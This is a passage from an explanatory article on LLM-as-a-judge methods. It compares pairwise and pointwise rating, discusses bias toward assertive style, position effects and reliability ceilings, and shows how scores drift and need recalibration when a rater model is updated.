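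The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad response, which raised the results. The reference labels are also only a proxy for quality, so if they are biased toward a confident style, a rater with the same bias will look accurate. The advantage did not carry over to every task. When the model had to pick the best of four responses under strict accounting of the text it processed, full pairwise comparison did worse than scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small test of GPT-5.

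The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. A model comparing two responses almost always picks one. That helps when the responses differ in quality, as most of Landesberg's did, and does harm when they differ only in style, as in Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test. Suppose a model gives two equally good responses the same score but, when asked to compare them, picks the more assertive one 70% of the time. A reward model would learn nothing about assertiveness from the equal scores, but a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the comparisons will score the more assertive response 0.85 higher, since log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

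Anand tested whether comparison makes model raters agree about which systems are best. With unlimited prompts and one rater, the reliability of the systems' scores can rise no higher than:

system variance / (system variance + system-by-rater variance)

When nine models gave scores from 0 to 5, this ceiling ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 across four sets of prompts. When four models compared each system with a fixed reference response, it was 0.99, but that test covered only 11 systems. A better choice of raters also closes much of the gap, since the ceiling for scoring rose to between 0.80 and 0.93 with six current models. High agreement does not show that the ratings are accurate, because raters who all favour assertive answers will agree about which systems are best and share the same bias.

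Comparing responses also added a position effect, which favored the system shown first by 8.6 percentage points. Scoring one response at a time can also have order effects. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that scores shifted with the order of the score options in the prompt and the order of the criteria. Shuffling the options a few times reduced the error for most models.

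Some of comparison's apparent advantage may also come from where scores fall on the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) measured model reviews of research papers against human scores. Comparison matched the human scores better at first, but its advantage disappeared after recalibration, so it had not ranked the papers better.

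Jeong and colleagues combine the two formats by having the model assess each response separately before it compares them. This reduced the bias on LLMBar, a test designed to mislead raters, and did better than separate scoring on MT-Bench. None of these experiments trained a model on the resulting labels. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-3.5's labels, and found that evaluation in each format favoured the reward model trained on labels in that format.

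### What happens when the model changes

A person's response style is fairly stable from year to year, but a provider can replace a model overnight. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays, and how severely the models rated changed in all five pairs. The table shows the effect of estimating an offset for the old model and still correcting for it after the update. Small differences in the table are due to rounding.

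| Update | Old offset | New offset | Error if the old correction stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 |

For the Nova and Llama updates, reusing the old correction produces larger errors than making no correction. Nova 2 Lite's scores are only 23 points too low, but adding the 148 points its predecessor needed makes them 125 points too high. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting platform, so changes in how the platform ran them could explain part of the shifts.

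Estimating a new offset from 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point drop almost entirely. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would be enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100.

Rescoring the same items also shows whether the rater or the responses changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, regularly mixes a fixed set of human-labelled items into the rater's work. A worse product cannot affect these items' scores, so any shift must come from the rater. The method works like a series of bets that the gap between the rater's scores and the human labels has changed. If it hasn't, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance that a stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. A developer can therefore check after every item without false alarms building up. In a test on HelpSteer2 responses, Li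 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the rater, and the method attributed the change to the rater in all 60 runs. A conventional test, repeated after every item, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

A new offset is enough only if nothing else has changed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals.

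| Update | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Share of the top 30% replaced | Pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower (uncertain) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 86% |

Zhang and Yang classify Qwen's update as mainly a change of offset, which a developer can correct. More than a third of its top proposals still changed, although some of that is random variation between runs. If an update changes the order of the items, no formula can convert old scores into new ones, because two items with the same old score may get different new ones. The developer then has to rescore everything with one version. For preference data, the developer also has to record which version gave each score and avoid building pairs from different versions' scores.

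The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Choosing 30% of the proposals at random would replace about 70% of the old selection, so the 59% turnover is not far from chance. No correction can recover differences missing from the scores, and Zhang and Yang advise against using such a rater. The model could still tell good proposals from flawed ones when asked to list defects, and rewording the scoring prompt restored some of the spread. On code reviews, its scores still separated good work from bad. A check after an update must therefore use the same prompt and the same kind of text as the real task.
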